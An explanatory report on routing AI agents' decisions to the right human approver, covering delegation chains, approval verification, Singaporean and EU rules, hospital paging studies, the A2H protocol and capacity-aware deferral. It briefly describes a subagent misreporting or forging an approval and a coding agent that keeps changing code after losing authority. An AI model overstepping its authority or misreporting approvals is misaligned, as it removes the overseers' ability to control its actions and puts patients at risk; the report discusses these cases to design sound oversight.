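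An escalation in this design needs the current state of the agent's work, the context of the decision, and a "target authority" who will decide. The system suspends the agent, registers a pending approval with the target and notifies them. The agent resumes only when the target replies. The target can reply with any of the six interruptions, not just a yes or no. For example, the patient's doctor could modify the proposed dose, or narrow the agent's permissions so that it can order a blood test but not change the prescription.

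Tallam allows an agent to escalate to a person, an automated workflow or another AI agent with more authority, so escalation in this design does not guarantee that a person decides. The definitions of "pause" and "defer" include a deadline, but the definition of "escalate" does not, so a request to a doctor who is off duty could wait indefinitely. The clinic would have to add a deadline and decide what happens when it passes, without treating silence as approval.

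An agent has to be told who can approve a decision, so the organisation has to settle who is responsible for each kind of decision before the agent encounters it. If nobody is responsible for decisions about blood thinner doses, the agent can still ask someone and get a reply, but the reply does not settle who was entitled to decide or who answers for the result. A shared inbox has the same problem, because anyone with access can approve a request but no particular person is responsible for answering it.

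A named owner's reply must also have some effect. Jarmak contrasts an advisory review, where the action can still go ahead after a rejection is recorded, with an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. Jarmak recommends testing a gate with a failure experiment. The clinic could propose a harmless change to a test record, have a doctor reject it, and check that the record stays the same.

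In Tallam's tests, the core software restricted delegated authority correctly on every trial and made each decision within microseconds. Tallam did not test the full system with live agents, leaving that to later work. The results show that software can apply limits quickly once someone has specified them, but not that companies will specify the right limits or name the right people.

### Authority along a chain of agents

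An agent often passes part of its work to other agents. In Tallam's design, each link in the chain must have less authority than the one before. The last agent can do only what every member of the chain may do:

effective authority = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃

Suppose the doctor may read the record, change doses, order tests and message the patient. The doctor lets a planning agent do all of these except change doses, and the planning agent uses a messaging agent that can message patients and book appointments. For this task, the messaging agent may only message the patient, because that is the only action all three are allowed to take. It may not book appointments, even if it may do so for other tasks. Expired permissions are also excluded.

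An agent may be able to send a request to anyone in the clinic, but asking someone for approval does not give them the authority to approve. The agent cannot give a reviewer authority over doses because it has none, so that authority must come from the clinic or the patient.

An instruction can change meaning as agents pass it on, even if their permissions are restricted. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe delegation as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically. In a long chain, each agent may pass on an instruction that looks acceptable while small misunderstandings accumulate. If the doctor says "no change tonight, I'll look at it in the morning", the messaging agent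 might tell the patient that the dose is fine. The doctor never approved that message, even though the agent had permission to send one.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or to refer to a person. They also call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. One of those controls is a steeper "authority gradient", meaning a larger difference in authority between the parties. They acknowledge that steep gradients have caused errors in aviation and medicine, partly because junior staff did not voice their concerns. An agent with less authority therefore needs a way to question instructions as well as limits on what it can do.

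*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers whether an AI agent may create other agents. Under US agency law, an agent can validly appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. AI systems are not agents in this legal sense, so the rule does not cover them, but the paper argues that the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to them because an AI agent can create more subagents than anyone could review. In the paper's proposed system, the organisation decides in advance whether an agent may delegate, and revoking one agent's authority also stops every subagent below it.

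### Checking who approved what

An approval may pass through several agents before it reaches the one that will act on it. Any of them could misreport it, and an attacker could forge one.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, covers messages whose source is unverified. If a user's message includes unverified text attributed to the business running the service or to Anthropic, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it would trust the user. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat what its subagents send back as information, not as instructions from someone it works for. Applied to approvals, this means that a subagent's message saying "the doctor approved the higher dose" is a report that an approval may exist, and the agent still has to find the actual approval.

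Anthropic lets an agent be less wary of unverified text that asks for more caution. This is sensible when stopping is harmless. But with the blood thinner, a false "no" could leave the patient at risk of a clot, so the agent should verify a relayed refusal too.

A clinic can more easily confirm that an agent's authority came from a doctor if it has a record of the whole chain of delegation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, requires an agent's credentials to identify whoever most recently delegated authority to it, but makes the full history optional. In a chain of three, the required field might name only another agent, so the clinic would need the optional history to see who started the chain.

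The approval must also apply to one specific action. Oracle's *Writing Text for Approvals* describes a workflow that does not link an approval or rejection to the report the person was supposed to review. The click only moves the workflow to its next step, so Oracle advises companies to word the request carefully. Careful wording helps an honest reader, but it does not show afterwards which version of the report they saw. For a dose change, the approval should specify the patient, the drug, the old and new doses and the test result behind the change, and be valid only once. If the agent changes any of these details, it has to ask again.

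*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an approval sent through the chat service Slack can change what an agent is able to do even though the approval's legal effect is uncertain. The clinic could still use chat to alert the doctor, then have the doctor log in to a system that verifies their identity and displays the exact change.

Facts can change between the approval and the action. The UT Austin slides divide the process into four steps: intent, approval, recheck and receipt. At the recheck, the clinic's software would confirm that no newer test result had arrived and that the doctor was still responsible for the patient. Jarmak describes a similar problem in which a coding agent loses its authority over a task to another agent without detecting the loss, and keeps trying to make changes. Only a check at the system it is trying to change can stop it. Changes from the agent that now holds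 the authority still have to pass the normal tests.

### Rules in Singapore and the European Union

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for AI agents in finance called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS developed it with banks and technology companies for agents that take actions such as starting payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. The agent must declare the action, and the system must assess the action and confirm that it is authorised.

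IMDA's general framework for agents calls for human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. This is compatible with having a checkpoint for every action if software handles the other checkpoints. SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS will expect from firms.

The EU's AI Act, unlike SAFR, is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under Article 26, overseers must have authority as well as competence and training, and organisations must give them the support they need. Article 14 requires designers to build a high-risk system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

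The Act does not define "authority", but Article 14 implies that it must include at least the power to override the system or switch it off. This power is narrower than the authority to approve the decision itself. For example, a technician may be allowed to shut down the clinic's agent but not to choose the patient's dose.

Article 14 also has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Unlike the doctor and the manager, these two people answer the same question, so the second check helps only if they don't both make the same mistake.

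If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If they look at the same blurred image and trust the same high score from the software, the figure could be close to 20%. Requiring both to confirm also means rejecting more true matches. If each person wrongly rejects 2%, the pair will reject about 4%. This trade-off is reasonable when acting against the wrong person does much more harm than missing the right one.

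The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can be especially harmful in these fields. The 2026 amendment also delayed the Act's high-risk rules, including this one. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

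## Finding and reaching the right person

Even when a clinic has settled who can approve a change of dose, its AI agent can still send the request to a doctor who has gone home. Hospitals had the same problem with pagers long before AI agents.

### Pages to the wrong doctor

In 2009 Brian Wong, a physician at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues published a study of two months of pager messages at two of the university's teaching hospitals. Staff sent 1,409 of the 10,190 messages (14%) to the wrong physician, according to *Getting the (Right) Doctor, Right Away* (Gupta and Khanna, 2016). Of the misdirected messages, about 15% (roughly 210) were emergencies and about a third needed a reply within an hour.

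Wong and his colleagues counted a page as misdirected only if the physician was off duty and out of the hospital (HealthDay, *Pages to Doctors Don't Always Hit the Mark*, 2009). They would not have counted a page to a doctor who was at work but not involved in the patient's care, so the full error rate was probably higher. They did not know whether any patient came to harm.

Some of the errors were copying mistakes. On a Saturday off, Wong himself got a page from a nurse who was trying to reach another doctor about a patient with chest pain. Somebody had swapped two numbers when copying the paper schedule onto a whiteboard, and the right doctor had been available all day. Some nurses looked for numbers in charts and others on the whiteboard. The errors also clustered around doctors' absences, with 36% of the misdirected pages sent on the day after the doctor's on-call shift, 22% in the evening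 and 21% during half-days reserved for teaching. The two hospitals used different paging systems but had similar results, so the technology was probably not the main cause.

Wong moved the pager numbers on the general medicine wards into one online list, linked it to the doctors' schedules and removed the other copies. On each of four teams, one resident (a doctor in training) answered all the team's pages during a shift. A nurse could now page "Team A", and the system would look up the resident on duty. Wong told HealthDay that the change had nurses thinking of physicians "as a role instead of a person", and that maintaining the list took about two hours a month. The hospital was still studying the effect when Kim (2009) described the new system in *Less is More*.

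### Roles and the people who hold them

The role needed for a given decision seldom changes, but the person holding that role changes at every shift. Gupta and Khanna describe a radiologist who saw a collapsed lung on the X-ray of a woman whose heart had stopped after hip surgery. The radiologist knew that the patient's "first call" physician had to be told at once but didn't know who that was, and so had to phone the recovery unit and ask a nurse to look it up. The patient recovered despite the delay.

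At Gupta and Khanna's hospital, every patient's record must now list exactly one first-call team, otherwise a warning appears. Each team has a permanent pager number, which the incoming doctor forwards to their own pager at the start of a shift. CHS Buffalo's *Guidelines for Establishing Treatment Teams* (2019) similarly requires the clinician responsible for a patient at a given time to be "recognizable, correct, and reachable".

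Kolek, Zibrat and colleagues (2018) report the strongest results in *'Who's Covering This Patient?'*. At the University of Chicago Medical Center, they added a field to each patient's record for the licensed clinician primarily responsible. By the end of the nine-month study, 98.6% of patients had exactly one name in that field at noon. That name could still be wrong, so a more informative measure is the share of critical laboratory results that staff reported directly to a licensed clinician, which rose from 18.0% to 87.8%.

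Other hospitals improved less. *Paging the Right Resident the First Time on General Internal Medicine* (Carson, Gottheil and colleagues, 2019) reports on a project that put the day's assignments on screens in a Canadian hospital and changed how the switchboard directed calls. Weekly pages per team fell from 133 to 82, but the share of nurses who said they often or always knew which resident had which patient rose from zero to only 38.1%. *Using Quality Improvement Methods to Enhance Nurse-Physician Communication* (Sopko, Fausone and colleagues) found that teaching nurses how to identify the right doctor made little difference at a veterans' hospital in Tennessee, where misdirected pages stayed at about 12 a week. The nurses were relying on admission orders, some of which were out of date.

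A contact system that works well can also become less reliable when a hospital adds another one. Shieh, Chi and colleagues (2014) reported in *Assigning a team-based pager for on-call physicians reduces paging errors* that nurses at Stanford's hospital felt much more confident about how to contact the correct physician once each team had its own pager. In 2018 the hospital introduced a messaging app with a separate list of the people assigned to each patient. Joshi, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Covering provider* that doctors who covered a night shift often forgot to remove themselves from the list, so a nurse might see several names and have to guess which person to contact.

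Joshi and colleagues created a "Covering Provider" role that only one person can hold at a time. Assigning the next doctor automatically removes the last one. The typical nurse reported that the first person contacted was the wrong one several times a week before the change and several times a month afterwards. Only 19 of 95 nurses answered the second survey, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A clinic could recreate the original problem by giving its agent a separate list of people that nobody updates at the end of a shift.

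### A2H, a protocol for contacting people

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool pause and request input from a person. But the request goes to whoever is using the application, as Toloka's *Human-in-the-loop for AI agents* points out, and that person may not know the answer.

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a protocol that would let an agent look for someone else. Each person has a "Human Card" in a shared registry, with five fields:

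H = ⟨ID, P, S, E, δ⟩

ID is a unique address for the person. P is a profile with their name, role and time zone, and S is a set of expertise tags. E lists the ways to contact them, such as email or Slack, and δ is their current status (available, busy or offline).

The agent contacts a person when one of three triggers applies. The first is ambiguity, when the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a threshold. The second is criticality, when the action is irreversible, such as deleting a database. The third is exhaustion, when the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed number of steps. The agent then prepares a message explaining why it is asking, what has happened so far and what it needs from the person.

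| Request | Purpose | Reply | What the agent does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Authorising a high-risk action | Allow or deny | Stops immediately |
| Clarification | Choosing between plausible options | One of the options | Pauses that line of work |
| Solicitation | Getting missing information, such as a file | The information | Waits for it |
| Notification | Reporting progress or completion | None required | Carries on |

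An agent that needs an answer can wait in two ways. In a blocking wait, the agent keeps its work open and checks for a reply. Liang and colleagues intend this mainly for permission and urgent clarification. In a non-blocking wait, the agent saves its work, sends the request and shuts down until the reply arrives. If the patient's own doctor cannot answer until morning, the clinic should use a non-blocking wait, even though the request is for permission.

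### The server repair

Liang and colleagues demonstrate A2H with a simulated repair. An online shop's checkout service has a memory leak, and an agent traces the problem to the configuration of Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. The agent needs to find the service's owner, so it searches the registry:

Find(h ∈ Registry | "kubernetes" ∈ h.S ∧ h.δ = AVAILABLE)

The agent searches for anyone available with the tag "kubernetes" and finds Bob, a senior engineer. It has a fix but cannot tell which of two configuration files is in use, and its confidence is below the threshold of 0.8. It sends Bob a Slack message with a button for each file, and Bob picks the production file. The agent then wants to restart the live system, which the protocol's settings flag as critical. Bob reviews the changes and approves the restart.

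The repair succeeds, but the search did not look for the service's owner. It would also have matched a contractor from another department who knows Kubernetes and is free. Bob is the only person in the scenario, so the simulation could not expose this mistake.

Bob's card includes the tag "approver", but the search doesn't use it. Adding it to the search would help only a little, because the tag doesn't specify what Bob can approve. A sample card for another engineer lists both "python" and "deployment_approval", which mixes a skill with a form of authority. The agent also sends both of its questions to Bob after a single search. The first question, which file to pick, requires knowledge of the service, and the second, whether to approve the restart, requires authority over it. In many companies, different people would have that knowledge and that authority.

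The published card has no field for a verified licence, a limit on authority or an expiry date. Someone could add a tag such as "licensed_physician", but the card would not show whether a medical board had confirmed the licence or the person had entered the tag themselves. Liang and colleagues do not specify what the agent should do if the search finds nobody or ten people.

### Reasons to call a person

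A2H's ambiguity trigger works only if the agent's confidence is about the right thing. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system that sends financial questions to different software components. In one case study, it chose the correct component twice with a confidence of 0.87, but both answers were about the wrong company. On questions about share prices, its average confidence was 0.68, yet it chose the correct component all ten times. Similarly, an agent at the clinic could be confident that a message is about a blood thinner but have the wrong patient's file open.

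Some systems use the conversation history to determine when to involve a person, rather than relying on a single confidence score. The customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps running records of attempts at clarification and requests for a person. Signals in a message can prompt a possible handover, but whether it happens depends on fixed rules that take account of the earlier conversation. In a clinic, a similar record could prompt a consultation when a patient mentions a new bruise on three separate days, even if no single message would have done so.

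*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes what each person can contribute in terms of capabilities, information and authority. Each is a separate reason for an agent to consult someone. For the blood thinner, the agent might need a haematologist's judgement, the patient's account of missed doses and the prescribing doctor's approval.

Treating authority as a separate reason to consult a human fills a gap in A2H. If the agent is certain about a small dose change that the clinic can reverse the next day, the three triggers might not apply, but the doctor still has to approve the change.

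Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, to test the framework with 32 people, half of whom planned trips while the other half wrote story outlines. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy when the agent led the work and called on the person at selected points, compared with 72.7% when the person led and used the AI as a tool. The stories also received higher ratings when the agent led. This supports having agents ask people for specific contributions at specific moments, but each agent had only one person to call, so the experiment did not test how to choose between people.

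The participants also described their own authority in a questionnaire, stating how many decisions they wanted to make themselves and how much personal information they would share. That is reasonable for someone planning their own holiday, but a clinic cannot let its staff declare their own authority over patients' doses.

### A fuller lookup for the blood thinner

For the low test result, the clinic's agent needs a search with more conditions than a tag and a status. It could work in seven steps:

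1. Describe the decision: the drug, the proposed change, where the patient is now and when the answer is due.
2. Keep only people whose licence is current and covers this act in that place, according to the body that issued it.
3. Keep only people with authority over this patient's dose, for a change of this size, on this date.
4. Keep only people who may see the relevant part of the patient's record.
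5. Remove anyone below a minimum standard of expertise in dosing this drug, and rank the rest by the evidence for their expertise.
6. Check who is on duty and can answer in time.
7. Send a short request to the highest-ranked person, release the record when they accept, and start a timer.

Steps 2 to 5 define the set of people qualified to make decision d:

Q(d) = {h : L(h, d) ∧ A(h, d) ∧ P(h, d) ∧ X(h, d) ≥ m}

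L, A and P stand for the licence, authority and privacy tests. X is the person's estimated expertise in this kind of decision, and m is the minimum the clinic accepts. Without m, the ranking would always produce a top candidate, even if nobody on the list had adjusted a blood thinner in years.

In the invented clinic, step 2 removes the manager and the haematologist in another state, and step 3 removes the dermatologist and the local haematologist. Only the patient's own doctor remains, and step 6 shows that they are off duty. An A2H-style search for the tag "blood thinners" and the status "available" would return the two haematologists, neither of whom is allowed to decide.

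Checking availability last lets the agent tell the clinic that one person is qualified but away until morning. If the agent began with everyone on duty, it would end with an empty list and no explanation. When several people are both qualified and available, the clinic also has to consider their workload.

Step 1 deserves as much care as the filters, because an error there misdirects every later step. In FinVeriQA's tests, keyword rules chose the right component for 65% of questions, and a more capable classifier did so for 85%. The keyword rules also misclassified a question about "share buybacks" as a request for investment advice, which the system refused, until the developers made the rules match whole words. *Scriptorium* (2026), a library search system with several AI assistants, asks the user to clarify when its routing confidence is below 0.7. The clinic's agent could do the same,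 for example by asking a nurse whether the low result looks like a dosing problem or a laboratory error.

The clinic can run the lookup in advance for each common kind of decision and every hour of the coming week to find times when nobody is available. If the lookup shows nobody available to decide on blood thinner doses after six every evening, the clinic can arrange for a covering doctor or give a pharmacist authority within set limits.

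### When nobody qualifies or nobody answers

If nobody qualifies, the agent should report who came closest and which requirement each person didn't meet, because some gaps are easier to fix than others. For example, if a local haematologist lacks only the authority to approve, someone at the clinic may be able to grant it by phone. The agent should not relax the requirements itself, because it would then be choosing who is allowed to make the decision.

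The agent needs a time limit and a next person to contact in case a qualified person does not answer. PerfectServe's *Advanced Clinical Collaboration for Hospitals and Health Systems* advertises a messaging system that automatically escalates unread messages. But a doctor may open a message and then rush to an emergency, so one timer should run until the doctor accepts the request and a second until they decide. The next person must pass the same tests as the first, because a chain that follows the hierarchy could end with a clinic manager who may not be qualified.

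Suppose three qualified doctors are on duty and each answers within 20 minutes 80% of the time. If their failures to answer are independent, the chance that none of them answers within an hour is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

The chance that all three people miss a message is less than 1% if they miss messages for unrelated reasons, but it could be close to 20% if they usually miss them for the same reason, such as a fault in the messaging system. A phone call is therefore a better last attempt than a fourth message through the same app. Asking all three at once would be faster, but it interrupts two people unnecessarily and may produce conflicting answers.

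The chain also needs a final step. A clinician could set a rule in advance that a slightly low result waits until morning with the dose unchanged. Under the same rule, a result below a certain level, or any report of bleeding or symptoms of a clot, would go to an emergency service. The agent can apply this rule without making a new medical judgement, provided the clinician has defined the levels and symptoms clearly.

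### Keeping the directory accurate

No single person at the clinic knows everything the lookup needs, so each fact should come from whoever learns of a change first.

| Fact | Best source | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The licensing body's register | On renewal, expiry or discipline |
| Authority | The person who granted it | When roles, patients or limits change |
| Access to records | The clinic's privacy or records staff | When someone joins, moves or leaves |
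| Expertise | Test cases and past decisions | Gradually, as evidence accumulates |
| On duty | The doctors handing over and taking over | At every shift |

Small error rates add up across these sources. If the entries for licence, authority and duty are each correct 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 59 in 1,000 requests would depend on at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059). An agent may also be worse than a nurse at noticing such errors, because a nurse may know, for example, that a listed doctor has retired.

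A wrong role can also give someone powers they should not have. *Everything's so Role-Specific* describes the US Department of Veterans Affairs' move to a new records system. Somebody had entered a new nurse as a physician, so the nurse could order drugs. Other nurses could submit orders for the opioid oxycodone but not for a flu shot. An agent that looked for a prescriber in those records could have sent a dose decision to a nurse with no licence to make it.

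Official registers can prevent some of these errors. US state medical boards publish the status of doctors' licences and certain disciplinary actions. Nursys, a service of the nursing boards, does much the same for nurses and can send alerts when a licence changes. In Britain, the General Medical Council's register shows whether a doctor has a licence to practise and is on the specialist register. A listing in the US registry of provider identification numbers does not prove that someone has a licence. The directory should store the date of the last check and each person's licence number, since two doctors can share a name.

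A register cannot supply the rest of the table, such as whether a doctor has recently adjusted blood thinners, has authority over a particular patient or is at work this evening. The clinic needs named people to keep those facts up to date, and it helps if updating them is part of something they already do. With Stanford's Covering Provider role, for example, handing over to the next doctor also corrects the record.

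The contact lists used for automated messages need the same maintenance. The hospital in *Stakeholder Perspectives on an Inpatient Hypoglycemia Informatics Alert*, a study of software that warns of low blood sugar, later required every service to list either a named person or a service pager. A clinic can also have its agent report each request that reached the wrong person, so that someone corrects the entry before the next request.

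Some companies sell a service that matches agents with experts. Toloka offers agents access to a network of specialists, and gives its size as both "20,000+" and "over 10,000". It says it matches requests to people by track record, availability and certification, and that most tasks take hours. The clinic would still have to confirm a specialist's licence and authority before letting them decide on a dose.

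## Sharing scarce experts among many requests

The seven-step lookup finds the best available reviewer for one request. If the clinic's agent ran it separately for every request on a busy evening, one highly ranked doctor could receive all of them while a slightly less accurate colleague had nothing to do. Each request uses up some of a reviewer's capacity, the number of consultations they can handle properly in a given time, so the right reviewer for one request depends on which other requests are waiting.

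### Two cases and two reviewers

Suppose two requests arrive together, and reviewers A and B each have time for one.

| Case | A's error rate | B's error rate | Extra errors if B decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2% | 6% | 4 percentage points |
| Case 2 | 5% | 30% | 25 percentage points |

A is better at both cases. If the agent gives case 1 to its best reviewer, A, B has to take case 2, and the expected number of errors is 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. The opposite assignment gives 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, about a third as many. A prevents more errors on case 2, where B is much worse. Economists call this comparative advantage.

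Licensing can rule out the better assignment. If B has no licence for case 1, the agent can either accept 0.32 expected errors now or have A decide both cases in turn, which lowers the expected errors to 0.07 but delays one decision. Waiting is better if the delay does less than a quarter of the harm of a wrong decision, since 0.32 − 0.07 = 0.25. A should then start with the case where delay would do more harm.

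If each reviewer takes one case, there are only two ways to assign two cases to two reviewers, but more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten cases to ten reviewers. An agent therefore needs a systematic way to choose.

### Planning a whole batch

Early research on learning to defer mostly ignored workload. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that the standard rule therefore sends every case to one expert if that expert is better than everyone else on all of them. Their method, DeCCaF, plans a batch of cases at a time, such as a day's work.

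DeCCaF first trains a classifier to estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. A second model estimates the same probability for each expert on each case. It can learn from records in which only one expert judged each case, the kind most organisations have. A solver then chooses the assignments for the whole batch.

The solver takes its limits from a capacity matrix H, a table with a row for each batch and a column for each expert. The entry H(b, j) is the number of cases in batch b that expert j can take, so a day off is a zero. Written in terms of errors, the solver minimises

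Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where eᵢⱼ is the estimated chance that decision-maker j gets case i wrong, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if j receives the case and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and no expert receives more than H(b, j). The example with A and B is a small version of this problem, with a capacity of one each. Alves and colleagues did not consider licences, but a clinic could add them by fixing Aᵢⱼ at 0 for every reviewer who may not decide a case.

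In training, DeCCaF gives more weight to cases where a mistake would be more serious. Alves and colleagues tested it on a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. About 1.1% of the artificial applications were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these about equally among nine simulated fraud analysts and the classifier. The analysts' error rates depended on the details of each application.

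The tests covered six scenarios, combining two false-alarm rates with three cost ratios. For three of these scenarios, the table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 cases, counting each missed fraud as 1.

| Method | 5% false alarms, missed fraud about 18 times as costly as a wrong rejection | 15% false alarms, same costs | 5% false alarms, missed fraud about 88 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
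| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 | 0.96 |
| Classifier decides everything | 4.58 | 4.01 | 0.96 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Highest-scoring expert with room left | 3.63 | 3.55 | 0.84 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 | 0.79 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4%. It was significantly better than choosing the highest-scoring expert with room left in five of the six scenarios. In one scenario, it did no better than random assignment because the solver relied on estimates of which analysts would be right, and those estimates were worse than chance.

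The results don't show how much of the gain came from planning the batch as a whole, because DeCCaF also models all the experts together, while the method it beat models each one separately. The analysts were simulated, so their accuracy did not fall as they worked through their cases.

The method could also distort the performance records it relies on. If it sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's accuracy will appear to fall. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data.

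### Reviewers who change as they work

Later methods loosen some of these assumptions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes work by Nguyen and colleagues that builds workload limits into training even when many of the experts' answers are missing. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, learn who is good at what while the work is going on. They prove that the best policy sends each case to the person or AI model with the highest value of

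μₐ(x) − λₐ

Here μₐ(x) is the accuracy of decision-maker a on a case like x, and λₐ is a "shadow price" for using some of a's limited capacity. In the example with A and B, any shadow price on A's time between 4 and 25 percentage points correctly assigns case 1 to B and case 2 to A. Adding 10 points to A's error rate, for example, makes it 12% on case 1, where B's is 6%, and 15% on case 2, where B's is 30%. With the right shadow price, an agent can assign requests one at a time and still keep A available for the cases that need A most.

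The right penalty for assigning a case to each decision-maker isn't known in advance, so the method keeps a running tally for each one. The tally rises when a decision-maker receives more than their planned share of cases and falls when they receive less. In tests on images, text and tables of data, this produced fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. One test paired a person's image labels with a neural network, but most used only software. Assigning 100 cases at once worked slightly better than assigning them one at a time, but caused a delay. Very large batches did worse because the system learned too late.

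Wu and colleagues define capacity as a long-run share of cases, so a doctor with a 10% share would receive twice as many requests on an evening when twice as many cases arrive. A clinic would also need an hourly limit.

A system can stop learning about people it no longer consults, as with the tired reviewer in the section on expertise. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* addresses this by occasionally picking an expert at random from everyone available. In a clinic, these random picks would affect real patients, so they should include only people qualified to decide the case.

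The system's own requests can also make an expert less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who warms up over the first cases and then tires. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. Only the cases the expert handles add to the fatigue, so each referral slightly changes the value of the next one. The system accounts for the expert's workload to date and keeps the total workload between a lower and an upper limit.

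Zhang and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than earlier ones when the AI handled the same share of cases. The experts were again simulated, with curves based on research in psychology. The model doesn't include recovery during a session, so breaks have no effect in it.

### Waiting in a queue

Requests usually arrive at irregular times rather than in batches. Suppose two specialists share ten requests an hour, which arrive at random times. Each specialist takes ten minutes per request on average, so can handle six an hour. The handling times also vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long.

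If five requests an hour must go to each specialist, the mean time from request to answer is:

1/(6 − 5) = 1 hour

If either specialist can take any request from a shared queue, it is:

1/(6 × (1 − (10/12)²)) ≈ 0.55 hours, or about 33 minutes

The specialists are busy 83% of the time (10/12) under both arrangements, but with separate queues, a request can wait for one specialist while the other is idle.

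Queues also grow quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. One more request an hour would raise the mean time to about 63 minutes in the shared queue and to two hours in the separate queues. A clinic that plans for its average evening will therefore have long delays on slightly busier evenings.

The shared queue is faster only if both specialists can handle every request about equally well. If unfamiliar cases raised the average handling time from ten minutes to just under eleven, the shared queue would be as slow as the separate ones. Sharing could also raise the error rate. If each specialist errs in 2% of cases in their own field and 6% in the other's, and half of the requests reach the wrong specialist, the overall rate doubles to 4%. As a compromise, each specialist could take their own requests first and, when idle, take suitable ones from the other queue.

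Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, take the queue into account when deciding whether to consult anyone. Their system refers an answer from a language model to human experts only if its estimated accuracy is below

1 − M/c

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of one more referral, including the delay it causes for later requests. M rises with the backlog, so the longer the queue, the less reliable an answer must be before the system refers it.

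The main experiments used penalties of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting request. A question arrived every round, but the experts could review only about one in three. With these penalties, the system should never refer an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when nobody is waiting. A clinic would set a much higher penalty for a wrong dose, so it would refer far more answers.

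The system also has to estimate how accurate the language model is, using only the answers that experts have reviewed. If a few early results make the model look better than it is, the system may stop referring those answers to experts and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

They tested this on school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical multiple-choice questions, using small language models that answered each question 20 times. On the medical questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models in the main tests were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning method. The experiments show how a queue should affect referrals, but they assumed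 that experts are always right, so they don't show how a long queue affects the experts.

### Several agents and one person's attention

Questions can also queue up for one person who runs several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models agents that each lack one fact, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do other work on the task. It can also send the person a question. The person is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to delays, searches, questions and answers.

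An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. If they contain it with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first, 21% after one failure and 4% after four. In one worked example, a waiting agent with no other work keeps searching until it has failed five times.

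An agent may be right to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits for an answer, and to search first if it doesn't. Being able to withdraw a question can also lead an agent to ask more often and still lower the total cost. In one example, it raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, but the task finished sooner and the expected cost fell from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

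The paper also proves that scoring each task on its own can't always identify the right question to answer first. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find the answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third task.

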